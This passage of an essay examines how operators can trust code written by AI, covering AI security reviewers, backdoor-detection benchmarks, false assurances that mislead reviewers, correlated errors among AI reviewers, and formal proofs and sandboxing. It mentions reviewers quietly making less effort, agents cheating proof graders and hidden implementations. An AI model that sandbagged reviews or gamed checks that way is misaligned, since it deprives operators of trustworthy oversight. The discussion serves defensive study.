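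A customer who rents a model through an online service can check far less, because Microsoft's scanner and any comparison with an original both need the weights. The customer may not even know which model wrote the code, since a provider can pass a request to a model other than the one requested. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* recommends that researchers save the model name returned with each answer. If operators did the same and a model later turned out to be compromised, they would at least know which of their programs it had written.

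## AI systems as security reviewers and debuggers

An operator who knows little about the model that wrote a program can still have other AI systems review the code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. It would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Skilled engineers had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third is useful, but Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms.

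AI systems have done better at debugging. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. In April 2026, Claude also made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

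An AI debugger's diagnosis is easy to check. If a model attributes crashes to a setting, an engineer who still has enough debugging skill can change the setting and see whether the crashes stop. No similar experiment can check an AI reviewer's report that a program has no hidden functions.

### More flaws than people can fix

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and considered the model dangerous because it was so good at finding vulnerabilities. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the company responded with Project Glasswing, an initiative worth over $100 million to secure important software. In the project's first weeks, the model found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity.

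Anthropic's *ANT-2026-110HTZ5M · jsrsasign* (2026) describes a later finding in jsrsasign, a JavaScript library for digital signatures. Outside a web browser, the library could fall back on an ordinary random number generator that is unsuitable for making keys. An attacker could then recover a private key and forge signatures. TrueCrypt's auditors had found a similar weakness in how that program gathered randomness. The report on jsrsasign names the file and suggests a fix, so a maintainer can check the finding by reading a small amount of code.

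Maintainers cannot keep up with such reports. Project Glasswing's first weeks produced so many findings that, according to Anthropic, the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to fixing them. Until a flaw is fixed, other people with a similar model may find it too. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks, so more than one company had this ability.

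It is also unclear how much work went into separating real flaws from false alarms. Schneier points out in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time, but that Anthropic did not disclose how often the model had flagged sound code. Researchers who tested similar models found that the ones that caught nearly every real bug also reported plausible flaws in patched code.

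### The NSA's elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026 an AI system explained something about elliptic curves that had puzzled cryptographers for a quarter of a century. Many secure web connections rely on these curves, which are equations with carefully chosen constants. NIST published a set of them in 2000, including the widely used P-256. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda explains that some of the constants were derived by applying a hash function to an arbitrary number called a seed, to show that nobody had chosen them for a hidden purpose. But the seeds came from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, which did not reveal how it made them. The agency could have tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

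Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who reportedly generated NIST's elliptic curve seeds, said in 2015 that they were hashes of a joke phrase. He had forgotten the phrase, and he died in 2023. Valsorda offered a reward for recovering it. Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, relayed the view that recovering the phrase would be "a pretty devastating blow" to the theory that the design was malicious.

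An Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model where the seeds came from, without mentioning the phrase. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes how the model solved the problem in under half an hour:

1. It guessed that the NSA had used an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s, and compared 34 possible arrangements with the published seeds.
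2. In several seeds, the top bit of every 32-bit block was zero. A generator called `lrand48`, from the standard C library, leaves this trace because it produces 31-bit numbers. The odds of a coincidence were 1 in 5,810.
3. `lrand48` keeps a hidden 48-bit number X, which it replaces at each step with (25214903917 × X + 11) mod 2⁴⁸, and it outputs only the leading bits. The model worked out X from the seeds. For P-256 and similar curves, each step had left fewer bits in the seed, so the model needed an algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices.
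4. The rule also works in reverse, so the model ran the generator back to its starting value. This turned out to be the computer's clock time.

The recovered times fall between May 1997 and April 1998. For P-256, the generator started on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd it produced. According to News.at's *P-256 und die NSA*, the NSA took the first seed in each run that gave a valid curve, and running the generator forwards reproduces all 160 bits of the seeds.

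A dishonest designer would therefore have had far less freedom than people feared. If the NSA had been free to choose any seed, it could have tried as many as its computers could handle. This procedure let it choose only when to start the generator, and those eleven months contain about 29 million seconds. By trying different start times, the agency could still have found a secret weakness that affected one curve in a million, but almost certainly not one that affected only one in a trillion. The discovery makes a backdoor much less plausible but doesn't rule it out. The seed of one other curve, B-163, remains unexplained, as do the starting points used for calculations on P-256 and three other curves.

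Readers don't have to trust Claude to accept this result, because the researchers published their code and Valsorda confirmed the answer independently. The result shows that an AI system can sometimes explain part of a program after its author has died and the documentation has disappeared. It also suggests a precaution against the random-features backdoor, which relies on random numbers that nobody has to account for. Operators could require suppliers to generate these numbers by a procedure that outsiders can repeat.

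### Searching binaries for planted backdoors

An operator usually wants to know whether a program contains a backdoor, rather than what caused a known anomaly. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could tell this without source code. They worked with Michał Kowalczyk of Dragon Sector, the group that investigated the Newag trains.

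To build the BinaryAudit benchmark, researchers added backdoors by hand to open-source network programs, such as web servers, and compiled them. AI agents received each binary along with free disassemblers and decompilers. In most tasks, the agents had to give the address of the function containing the backdoor, and in the others they had to report that a clean program had none. A skilled person could spot the backdoors relatively easily, because the researchers made little effort to hide them.

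Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in a web server within five minutes. It searched the program's text for suspicious words and found nothing, then listed the outside functions that each part of the program used. One library could run system commands, and the model traced this ability to a function that executed any command sent in an undocumented part of a web request. The function's name, which had survived compilation and mentioned a "debug header", was a further clue, though a more careful attacker would have removed or changed it.

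Claude Opus 4.6 missed a seven-line backdoor in dnsmasq, a program that assigns addresses on a network. It found the right function and detected that it ran a system command, but attributed this to dnsmasq's legitimate feature for running scripts. It did not trace the command to its source, a message that anyone on the network could send. Human reviewers make the same kind of mistake in the Underhanded C Contest, where each suspicious line has an innocent explanation.

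Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* gives the benchmark's latest results. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors, and Gemini raised false alarms on 17% of clean programs. A version of GPT-5.2 found 46% with no false alarms. The previous best score was 21%, by a model from March 2025, so progress was rapid. None of the listed models is newer than early 2026, so the leading models of December 2026 would probably do better. Xenos and Giannopoulos showed that later models could add features to small binaries without any tools.

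False alarms are more damaging when backdoors are rare. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) illustrates this with a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

Suppose that one program in 1,000 contains a backdoor and an operator uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to examine 100,000 programs. The model would detect 49 of the 100 backdoors but also flag almost 17,000 clean programs, so about one flagged program in 350 would contain a backdoor. It would clear the other 51 programs with backdoors, or about one in every 1,630 it cleared, so a clean verdict would reduce the chance that a program contains a backdoor by less than half.

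GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms, which is more encouraging, but the benchmark has only 33 tasks. Even 30 correct verdicts in a row on clean programs would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of almost 10%. Grabowski and colleagues would want a rate below 0.001% in practice. To demonstrate that, a reviewer would have to check about 300,000 clean programs without a false alarm.

Real attackers can also make a binary harder to analyse. A customer of the security company Quarkslab believed that AI had made obfuscation pointless. Quarkslab's researchers gave AI agents increasingly protected binaries and asked them to recover the text hidden inside. Quarkslab's *Defeating AI-assisted reverse engineering* concludes that the customer was wrong, "but not entirely wrong either".

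### Verdicts that change when the code does not

A reliable reviewer would give the same verdict on the same code regardless of who wrote it. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on vulnerable and sound code in three programming languages. They kept the code fixed and changed only the accompanying information. In separate comparisons, they varied whether the author was a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer, whether the request was to confirm that the code met security standards or to identify threats, and whether an earlier analysis had supposedly found the code safe or vulnerable.

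All eight models were susceptible to reassuring and alarming signals. The study compared their verdicts under the two versions of each signal, and the average effect was 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author. Most models flagged less code after a reassuring signal and more after an alarming one, although a few did the reverse for authors or earlier verdicts. The effect was 1.3 to 2 times as large for flaws that required an understanding of the code's purpose as for those with an obvious pattern.

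The alarming version mostly made the models more willing to flag code, not better at telling good code from bad, so an operator who used it every time would also get more false alarms. If a model goes from flagging 25 of 50 vulnerable functions and 15 of 50 sound ones to flagging 35 and 25, it flags ten more vulnerable functions but also raises ten more false alarms. Models often changed a verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw. The researchers limited each explanation to ten words, which may have reduced the quality of the models' reasoning.

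*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) studied more specific information, notes from an analysis tool about particular lines. It used 916 C and C++ functions with known vulnerabilities, each paired with its repaired version. Eleven model configurations from four vendors carried out 16,572 audits. In the main comparison, a model saw either true or false notes about the same operations. A false assurance might be that line 12 checks a value before the program uses it, when line 12 only ends the function. A false alarm might be that a repaired function lacks a check it contains.

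False assurances led models to miss more vulnerable functions. DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of them with true notes but only 64% with false assurances, and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each dropped by 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it. The DeepSeek model correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions after a false alarm, compared with 67% after true notes.

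The models' answers suggest why. When a note claimed that a check was missing, the DeepSeek model usually looked for the check, found it and disputed the note. It disputed at least 80% of false alarms but perhaps as few as 28% of false assurances, which it tended to repeat as fact without checking. Yet when Liu and Gao asked it in a separate request to verify each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

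Some models flag nearly everything, so neither kind of note can change their verdicts much. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far false notes moved verdicts towards their own claims, compared with true notes:

- For assurances, the shift is P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true note), measured on vulnerable functions.
- For alarms, it is P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true note), measured on repaired functions.

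They registered a prediction internally that the first shift would exceed the second, then tested seven new models. The first shift averaged +0.11 and the second −0.06. Six of the seven models fitted the prediction, while Kimi K2.6 flagged most functions regardless of the claims in the notes.

Telling a model to be careful did not reliably help. Presenting each assurance as a claim to verify raised detection by 18 points in one set of functions but by only 7 in a new set, and the smaller gain could have been chance. A separate verification step worked better. It used one request to check every note against the code and a second to carry out the audit with the refuted notes marked as false. On 300 held-out pairs, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. For an Alibaba model, the rise from 78% to 84% was not statistically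 significant.

The experiment covers single functions, not whole programs, and none of the models came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The seven new models also ran without extended reasoning, which might have prompted more checking. One DeepSeek model that used such reasoning at a low effort setting was not misled by false assurances. With no notes, however, it found 78% of vulnerable functions but also wrongly flagged 64% of the repaired ones, which is the pattern that worries Schneier.

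Attackers can also exploit these biases. Shahriar and colleagues showed that manipulation could make a reviewer miss up to 97% of the flaws it had previously detected. But in an experiment by Thornton, cited by Liu and Gao, misleading code comments had no significant effect on leading models. The experiment used 100 samples, so it is better evidence against a large effect than a small one. For a single model, a standard paired test could not confirm a loss of five detections out of 100, even if the comments had led to no new detections.

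### Reviewers that miss the same flaws

An operator who distrusts one reviewer can add another. Suppose that each misses 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss the same flaw 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they tend to miss the same flaws, the result is worse. When each reviewer misses a share p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss a flaw is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

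With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%.

| Correlation between misses | Flaws that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | None |

Further reviewers may add very little. Two reviewers could both miss 12% of flaws if one flaw in nine is invisible to every reviewer of this kind and each reviewer independently misses a tenth of the rest. A third reviewer would then reduce the share that all of them miss to 11.2%, and no number of reviewers could bring it below 11.1%.

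People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. The classic evidence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities worked separately from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs. Most versions failed extremely rarely, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if their failures were independent. Eight versions failed at once on two inputs. The shared failures occurred without copying, because some parts of the problem were harder and different students got them wrong.

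Language models have more in common than those students, because their developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random wrong guesses on a question with four options would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, likewise found that mistakes become more similar as models improve, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

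Neither study measured code review, so neither gives the value of ρ that an operator needs. The 2026 experiments on review also suggest that different models share weaknesses. In one study, all eight models responded to irrelevant context, and in the other, models from several vendors gave too much weight to false assurances. A single false note could therefore mislead several reviewers at once, although the studies did not test whether the models failed on the same functions.

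Correlated errors also affect how companies measure their agents' success. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, but another Claude model decided which sessions counted as successes. If both models miss the same errors, the second will count some failed sessions as successes.

An operator can estimate ρ, the correlation between two reviewers' misses, by planting known flaws and recording which ones each reviewer misses. If each misses 40 of 200 flaws and both miss the same 24, ρ is 0.5. This estimate is a much better basis for choosing a second reviewer than the company that made it. The estimate applies only to flaws like the planted ones, though. It will be too low if an attacker has chosen a backdoor because both reviewers miss it, or has tampered with a model that both were derived from.

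When a language model reviews code, a person or a conventional analysis tool may be a more useful second reviewer than another language model, even one that misses fewer flaws. Suppose a model misses 20% of flaws and a human reviewer misses 40%, but their misses are independent. Together they miss 8%, compared with 12% for two models that each miss 20% and whose misses have a correlation of 0.5. A human reviewer offers this advantage only if they can read the code.

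### Reviewers that make less effort

Error rates from tests are useful only if the reviewer works as hard on real code as it did in the tests. Suppose a model finds 80% of planted flaws in a test but, without disclosing it, makes less effort on some kinds of real code and finds only 50% of the flaws there. An operator who relied on the test would expect the model to miss one flaw in five in that code, when it actually missed half.

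An operator might never notice that an AI reviewer barely searched the code, because a review that finds nothing looks the same whether or not the search was thorough. To detect this, the operator has to plant flaws in code and submit it in requests that look exactly like real ones. The operator could also submit the same code with different descriptions of its purpose and compare the results.

A model may also give up on a problem it could solve because it underestimates its own ability. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that the model halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, in 60 hours, and made attacks on a weakened version of the standard cipher AES 200 to 800 times faster. Experts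 had missed both results in years of review, though neither affects systems in use. Yet the researchers had to keep pushing the model. One prompt quoted in Willison (2026) says the models tend to think the problem is impossible "so they don't try".

Each discovery cost about $100,000. Few operators would spend that much to examine one component, but an attacker might if the component protected something valuable enough. How thorough an AI review is therefore depends partly on the operator's budget. A report of no flaws means little without a record of how long the model searched and what it tried.

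### Asking the author to explain the code

Enthusiasts reply that an AI author can always explain its own code. This has some merit, because an explanation can save a lot of time. If an operator asks why the bank program makes an exception for accounts beginning with 99, the model might answer that these are the bank's own settlement accounts. The operator can then check that against the bank's list of accounts. If a customer's account begins with 99, either the explanation or the program is wrong.

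An explanation is valuable when it gives others a way to check it. Claude's explanation of the NSA seeds was convincing because anyone could run the generator from the stated time and get the same numbers. If Claude had only said the seeds were harmless, cryptographers would have had no more reason to believe it than to believe the NSA.

As Dykstra warned, an explanation can be incomplete even if every statement in it is true. A model might correctly describe 499 of a program's 500 functions and omit the one that sends card numbers to a thief. Somebody would have to compare the explanation with the whole program to notice the omission. The omission may not be deliberate. Liu and Gao cite research showing that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect what determined its answer.

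The explanation could also make a second reviewer less careful. "The program checks this value on line 12" is the kind of assurance that the models in *Trusting the Tool* tended to accept. An operator may therefore get a worse review by passing on the author's explanation with the code than by passing on the code alone.

It seems safer to have the reviewer examine the code before reading the explanation. In a preliminary test of this order, Liu and Gao found that true notes became slightly more useful, but detection under false assurances rose by only 5 points. Checking each claim separately against the code helped more. The operator could also ask another model to describe the code without seeing the author's explanation, then investigate any differences between the two.

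A person can settle a disagreement about what a line of Python does by reading the line. If the code is unreadable, the operator has to ask another model and take its answer on trust.

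## Proofs and confinement: safeguards that do not require reading the code

If AI reviewers disagree about code that an operator can't read, the operator could ask the code's author for a proof that it meets a specification, instead of seeking another review. The proof must use steps small enough for a simple program to check. The operator then has to understand the specification and trust the checker, but doesn't need to read the code or the proof, or trust whoever wrote them.

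Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. It is about 17 million lines long, more than anyone could read, and is written in Lean, a language for programs and proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit behind Lean ran the proof through its checker and announced "full confidence" in it the next day.

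Before anyone can prove that a program behaves correctly, somebody must write down how it should behave, as Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't need this step because mathematicians already agree on what it says. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out requiring proofs for software, since the program's author has to find the proof and the operator can refuse any program that arrives without one.

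### Proof-carrying code

Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), applied this idea to binaries from untrusted authors:

1. The operator publishes a safety policy. It lists the permitted operations, the conditions for each, and what the operator guarantees when the program starts (the precondition).
2. The author computes a logical formula from the program's instructions. If the precondition implies this formula, the program can never break the policy.
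3. The author proves that it does, and sends the proof along with the binary.
4. The operator recomputes the formula from the binary and checks that the proof fits it.
5. If it does, the operator can run the program any number of times without further checks.

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, give the example of an operating system that lets outside code use one entry in a table. The entry has a tag at address r and a data word at r + 8. Outside code may read both, but may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. The main part of the precondition is therefore:

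can_read(r) ∧ can_read(r + 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ can_write(r + 8))

A program that obeys this policy might be:

```
1  load the tag from r
2  if the tag is 0, go to line 4
3  write to r + 8
4  return
```

The author builds the formula backwards from the last line. Line 4 requires nothing. Line 3 requires can_write(r + 8), line 2 limits that requirement to cases where the tag is not zero, and line 1 adds can_read(r). The result is:

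can_read(r) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ can_write(r + 8))

This follows immediately from the precondition. If an attacker deletes line 2, the formula becomes can_read(r) ∧ can_write(r + 8), which doesn't follow from the precondition, so no valid proof exists. An attacker can still alter the program without detection, but only if the altered version also obeys the policy.

Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. They wrote the filters in assembly language, and the receiving computer took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check each proof. The filters then ran about ten times as fast as equivalent filters written in the usual interpreted language. The method would work equally well for a binary written by an AI model, because the check does not depend on where a program came from.

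The policy covered little besides memory access, so a filter that quietly dropped every message from one sender would have passed. The researchers' model of the processor also left out timing. Necula doubted that this way of generating proofs would scale to programs of realistic size, and hoped that compilers would eventually produce the proofs.

### What CompCert and seL4 prove and assume

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers have proved, roughly, that if a C program has well-defined behavior, the assembly code CompCert produces will behave in a way the source program allows. That would rule out compiler bugs like those Bauer, Cuoq and Regehr used to put a backdoor into sudo. The proof does not protect against a backdoor in the source code, which CompCert will translate faithfully. It also does not cover a C program that writes past the end of an array, because the C standard does not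 define how such a program behaves.

CompCert's correctness proof assumes that the proof checker is right and that the tools that turn CompCert itself into a binary are sound. The proof stops at assembly code, so the assembler and linker must also be trusted. In 2011, researchers tested CompCert with randomly generated programs and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages, kirancodes recalls in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*.

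seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating-system core whose main job is to keep other programs apart. The seL4 proofs connect several levels. The C code does what the specification says, and the specification enforces rules about which programs may read or change which data. For some processors, a further proof shows that the binary matches the C code, so the operator need not trust the compiler. Thompson's attack would therefore fail against seL4 itself on those processors.

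seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains. On ARM processors, the proofs take for granted about 340 lines of assembly code, along with some 1,200 lines that start the system. They assume that the hardware works and that no device overwrites the kernel's memory directly. The proof that secrets do not leak excludes timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes. People have to check these assumptions by other means, but they are far shorter than the code and proofs.

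### What a specification leaves out

Suppose an operator wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, but specifies only that each number in the output must be no larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains no numbers in the wrong order.

The operator can fix this by also requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each occurring as often as before. For the input [3, 1, 2], the only acceptable output is now [1, 2, 3]. But the specification still covers only the output. The proof would remain valid even if the function also sent the list to a thief, or paused for an hour whenever the list contained 1234567. If the function sorts bids by price, the specification allows equal bids to appear in any order, so the function could always put one company first in a tie.

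Leaving timing out of a proof has practical consequences. In *AxDafny* (2026), AI agents wrote verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming puzzles in Dafny, a language with an automatic prover. After translation into Python, six of the 52 passed the original tests, 44 ran too slowly and two used too much memory. The proofs did not reveal either problem, though the translation may be partly to blame for them.

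Proving that a program meets a good specification can nevertheless rule out hidden exceptions that testing would miss. Suppose the bank demands a proof that, for every account, reference number and amount, the program refuses the withdrawal if the amount exceeds the balance. The exception for accounts beginning with 99 makes that statement false, so no valid proof exists. The same is true if the exception applies only to one secret 64-bit reference number, or only to requests with a valid digital signature. No feasible amount of testing would reveal either exception, but a proof covers every input, however rare.

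If the bank's own settlement accounts are allowed to go below zero, the specification has to contain an exception for them, and someone at the bank has to recognise it as legitimate. Proof therefore requires people to understand the specification instead of the code. A hidden function can still go undetected if it uses behaviour the specification leaves out or an exception that nobody questions.

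A specification is not always shorter than the code. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) note in *A benchmark for vericoding* that some specifications simply repeat the algorithm. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, sees an advantage in this and suggests in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that a slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one. An AI system would write the fast program and prove that both give the same results. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), AI agents did this for both single functions and applications. People could then read the slow version while the computer ran the fast one.

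### How AI has changed the cost

Most software remains unverified because proofs take so much work. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) report in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* that CompCert has been in development for about 20 years, and that a single hard step in a proof about concurrent software can take an expert days.

AI systems have become much better at proving code correct in little more than a year. In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications, mostly for single functions, and asked for code with a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verification tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean. On VERINA, a set of 189 small Lean programs introduced in 2025, the best model initially tested proved only 4.9% of the statements in one attempt. Before the end of that year, a system from the company Harmonic had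 proved about 85%. By October 2026, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, 2026) had proved or disproved all 189, using an unmodified Claude model that could divide the work among many copies of itself.

Models can also write proofs that used to require specialists. Kan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 prove all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate results) in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. It also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard library. Earlier systems had proved 12% to 48% of the theorems they attempted, mostly on easier material. However, people had written all the lemma statements and had already published proofs of the Iris lemmas, which the model may have seen in training.

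Ordinary code is harder because proofs about it have to deal with numbers that outgrow the memory set aside for them, loops that might never end, and data that changes during execution. Ganguly and colleagues had a model write 2,045 Rust programs and translated them into Lean automatically. With 30 minutes per statement, their system proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements. It proved 84.1% of the edge cases but only 31.0% of the explicit contracts, arguably the statements an operator would most want proved.

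Verifying whole projects brings further difficulties. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 projects based on real software, with 2,705 specifications. Agents had 90 minutes per project to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent, running on GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but fully completed only 27 projects. Many of the missing proofs concerned properties of the whole system, such as whether an output accounts for every input. This is a serious gap for security, because a backdoor may violate a specification that was left unproved. The leading models of December 2026 are newer and would probably do better.

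In five cases, agents made the proofs easier by replacing a complicated algorithm with a simpler and slower one that met the same specifications. Proofs are also much longer than the code. In its median project, the GPT-5.5 agent wrote 65 lines of code and over 1,000 lines of proof. Such ratios would once have been impractical, but they matter less when a model writes the proof and a machine checks it.

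The best-known practical example is zlib, a widely used compression library. Claude converted it to Lean with little human guidance, and the converted version passed the library's existing tests. Claude also proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The work took about a week and 32,000 lines of proof, according to AI Engineer (2026). The first version of the theorem covered only data smaller than one gigabyte, but a later version from Lean (2026) lets the user choose the limit.

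Proofs also need maintenance. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code that Ochem had proved correct seven years earlier and never changed. A newer version of the prover could not confirm the proof, and he estimated that repairing it by hand would take several days. He gave the job to an AI agent. Ochem works for AdaCore, which sells verification tools.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

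Trying to prove a program correct often reveals that its specification requires too much. Ganguly and colleagues report that Harmonic's system proved 160 of the 189 VERINA tasks and disproved 23, which means that in those 23 either the program or its specification was wrong. Vero lets agents submit a proof that no program could satisfy a given specification, and these proofs revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

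A specification that requires too little gives no such warning, because it makes the proof easier. The zlib theorem would also be true if the compressor and decompressor both left the data unchanged. Only the tests and the published file format rule that out. The theorem also doesn't cover files compressed by other programs, so a decompressor that misbehaved only on a file an attacker had made by hand could still satisfy it.

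Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give the example of a function meant to return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is not negative, a function that always returns 0 passes, even for [5, 3, 7]. They also rebuilt an earlier system that writes Dafny programs. The prover accepted 99.1% of its programs on one benchmark, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no statement of what the result should be, which the system's instructions had never asked for. An operator who heard only that 99% of the programs were "verified" would badly misunderstand what the proofs showed.

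The researchers' own system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may have causes other than a poor specification.

One useful check is to turn the specification into a small program and give it answers that are known to be wrong. If a sorting specification accepts the empty list as an answer for [3, 1, 2], it is too weak. The operator needs only some examples of wrong answers for this, not the ability to read the code. But the check finds only mistakes that somebody has thought of, and nothing in it protects against a misunderstanding of the requirements, which Mark Seemann considers unavoidable in any language in *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?*

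### Between the proof and the running program

A valid proof of a good specification can still fail to describe what the computer does. The programmer behind the blog kirancodes removed the proofs and documentation from the Lean version of zlib and had a Claude agent attack what was left. In over 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found that a 156-byte file giving a false length for its contents could crash the part that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had verified. A second file of the same size, with a different false length, exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that every Lean program relies on.

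Another gap let researchers "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that a function for extracting part of a text gave one answer in Lean's logic and another in compiled code. The two answers contradict each other, and any statement follows from a contradiction. Lean's core checker was sound, and the trick worked only because the proof relied on compiled code as an extra assumption. That assumption appears when Lean lists the proof's assumptions, so an operator should request the list for every proof. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

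A dishonest author could create such a gap on purpose. Lean lets programmers attach a different implementation to a function, so the computer can run code that the proof does not describe. Vero's graders check for this trick and others. Rejections for cheating of some kind accounted for 14% of the specifications that the GPT-5.5 agent failed to complete.

The checker is small, and the Lean project lists several independent versions in different programming languages. An error or backdoor in one is unlikely to be in all of them. Wheeler used a second compiler for the same reason. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, adds that the checker should not come from the company that supplies the AI. He has a stake in the matter, but the advice is sensible whichever checker an operator chooses.

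### Confinement

An operator can also assume a program is hostile and limit the damage it could do. Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access it needs for its job. Memory isolation prevents a program from reading or changing other programs' data. With explicit permissions, it can open a file or contact a server only if someone has allowed it to. Engineers routinely use all three, including on software they wrote themselves.

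WebAssembly, a binary format that web browsers and many servers can run, combines them. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory, and none of its instructions can reach anything outside that block. It has no instructions for opening files or network connections either. To do anything beyond calculation, it must call functions that the surrounding system provides, and the binary has to list these functions openly as imports. The bank's program might have this list:

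```
read_balance(account)
pay(account, amount)
refuse(account, amount)
```

Anyone can read these lines, even if the rest of the program is incomprehensible. If none of the functions gives access to the network, the program cannot open a connection to a thief's server, however well its author hid the code to do it. This resembles the declared effects in some AI-first languages, but it works on a binary from any source.

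The XZ backdoor could interfere with logins because the SSH server loaded XZ's library into its own memory. If the library had run as a WebAssembly program that could only accept compressed data and return the decompressed version, it could not have accessed the login code. Firefox has confined several outside libraries in a similar way since 2021.

Confinement does not stop a program from giving wrong answers through permitted channels. A confined decompressor that unpacks a software update could slip malicious code into the result. The bank program's exception for accounts beginning with 99 uses only `pay`, which the program must be able to call. Volkswagen's software had to control the engine, and Newag's had to be able to keep a train from moving. A program can also leak secrets through a permitted channel, for example by hiding a card number in the reference number of a receipt it is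 allowed to email.

Operators can sometimes limit what a program is able to do. The bank could write its `pay` function to reject any withdrawal larger than the account balance. Even if the unreadable program requested such a withdrawal, it would not go through, and people would need to read only the few lines of `pay`. This works for rules that are simple to state and can be checked at the moment of action. It would not have worked for Volkswagen, because regulators had no simple rule for how the engine should behave on any road.

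Confinement also depends on the system that enforces it. A bug in a WebAssembly runtime could let a program escape its sandbox, and a program may be able to extract secrets from another on the same processor by measuring timing. Even inside a working WebAssembly sandbox, a buffer overflow can still corrupt the program's own data.

### Comparing the two safeguards

| | Proof | Confinement |
|---|---|---|
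| Cost | A specification and a proof for each program, with repairs after changes | A list of permissions for each program, and often some loss of speed |
| What it covers | Everything in the specification, for every input | Every attempt to go beyond the permissions |
| What it misses | Whatever the specification omits | Wrong answers and leaks through permitted channels |
| What people must understand | The specification and the proof's assumptions | What each permission allows |
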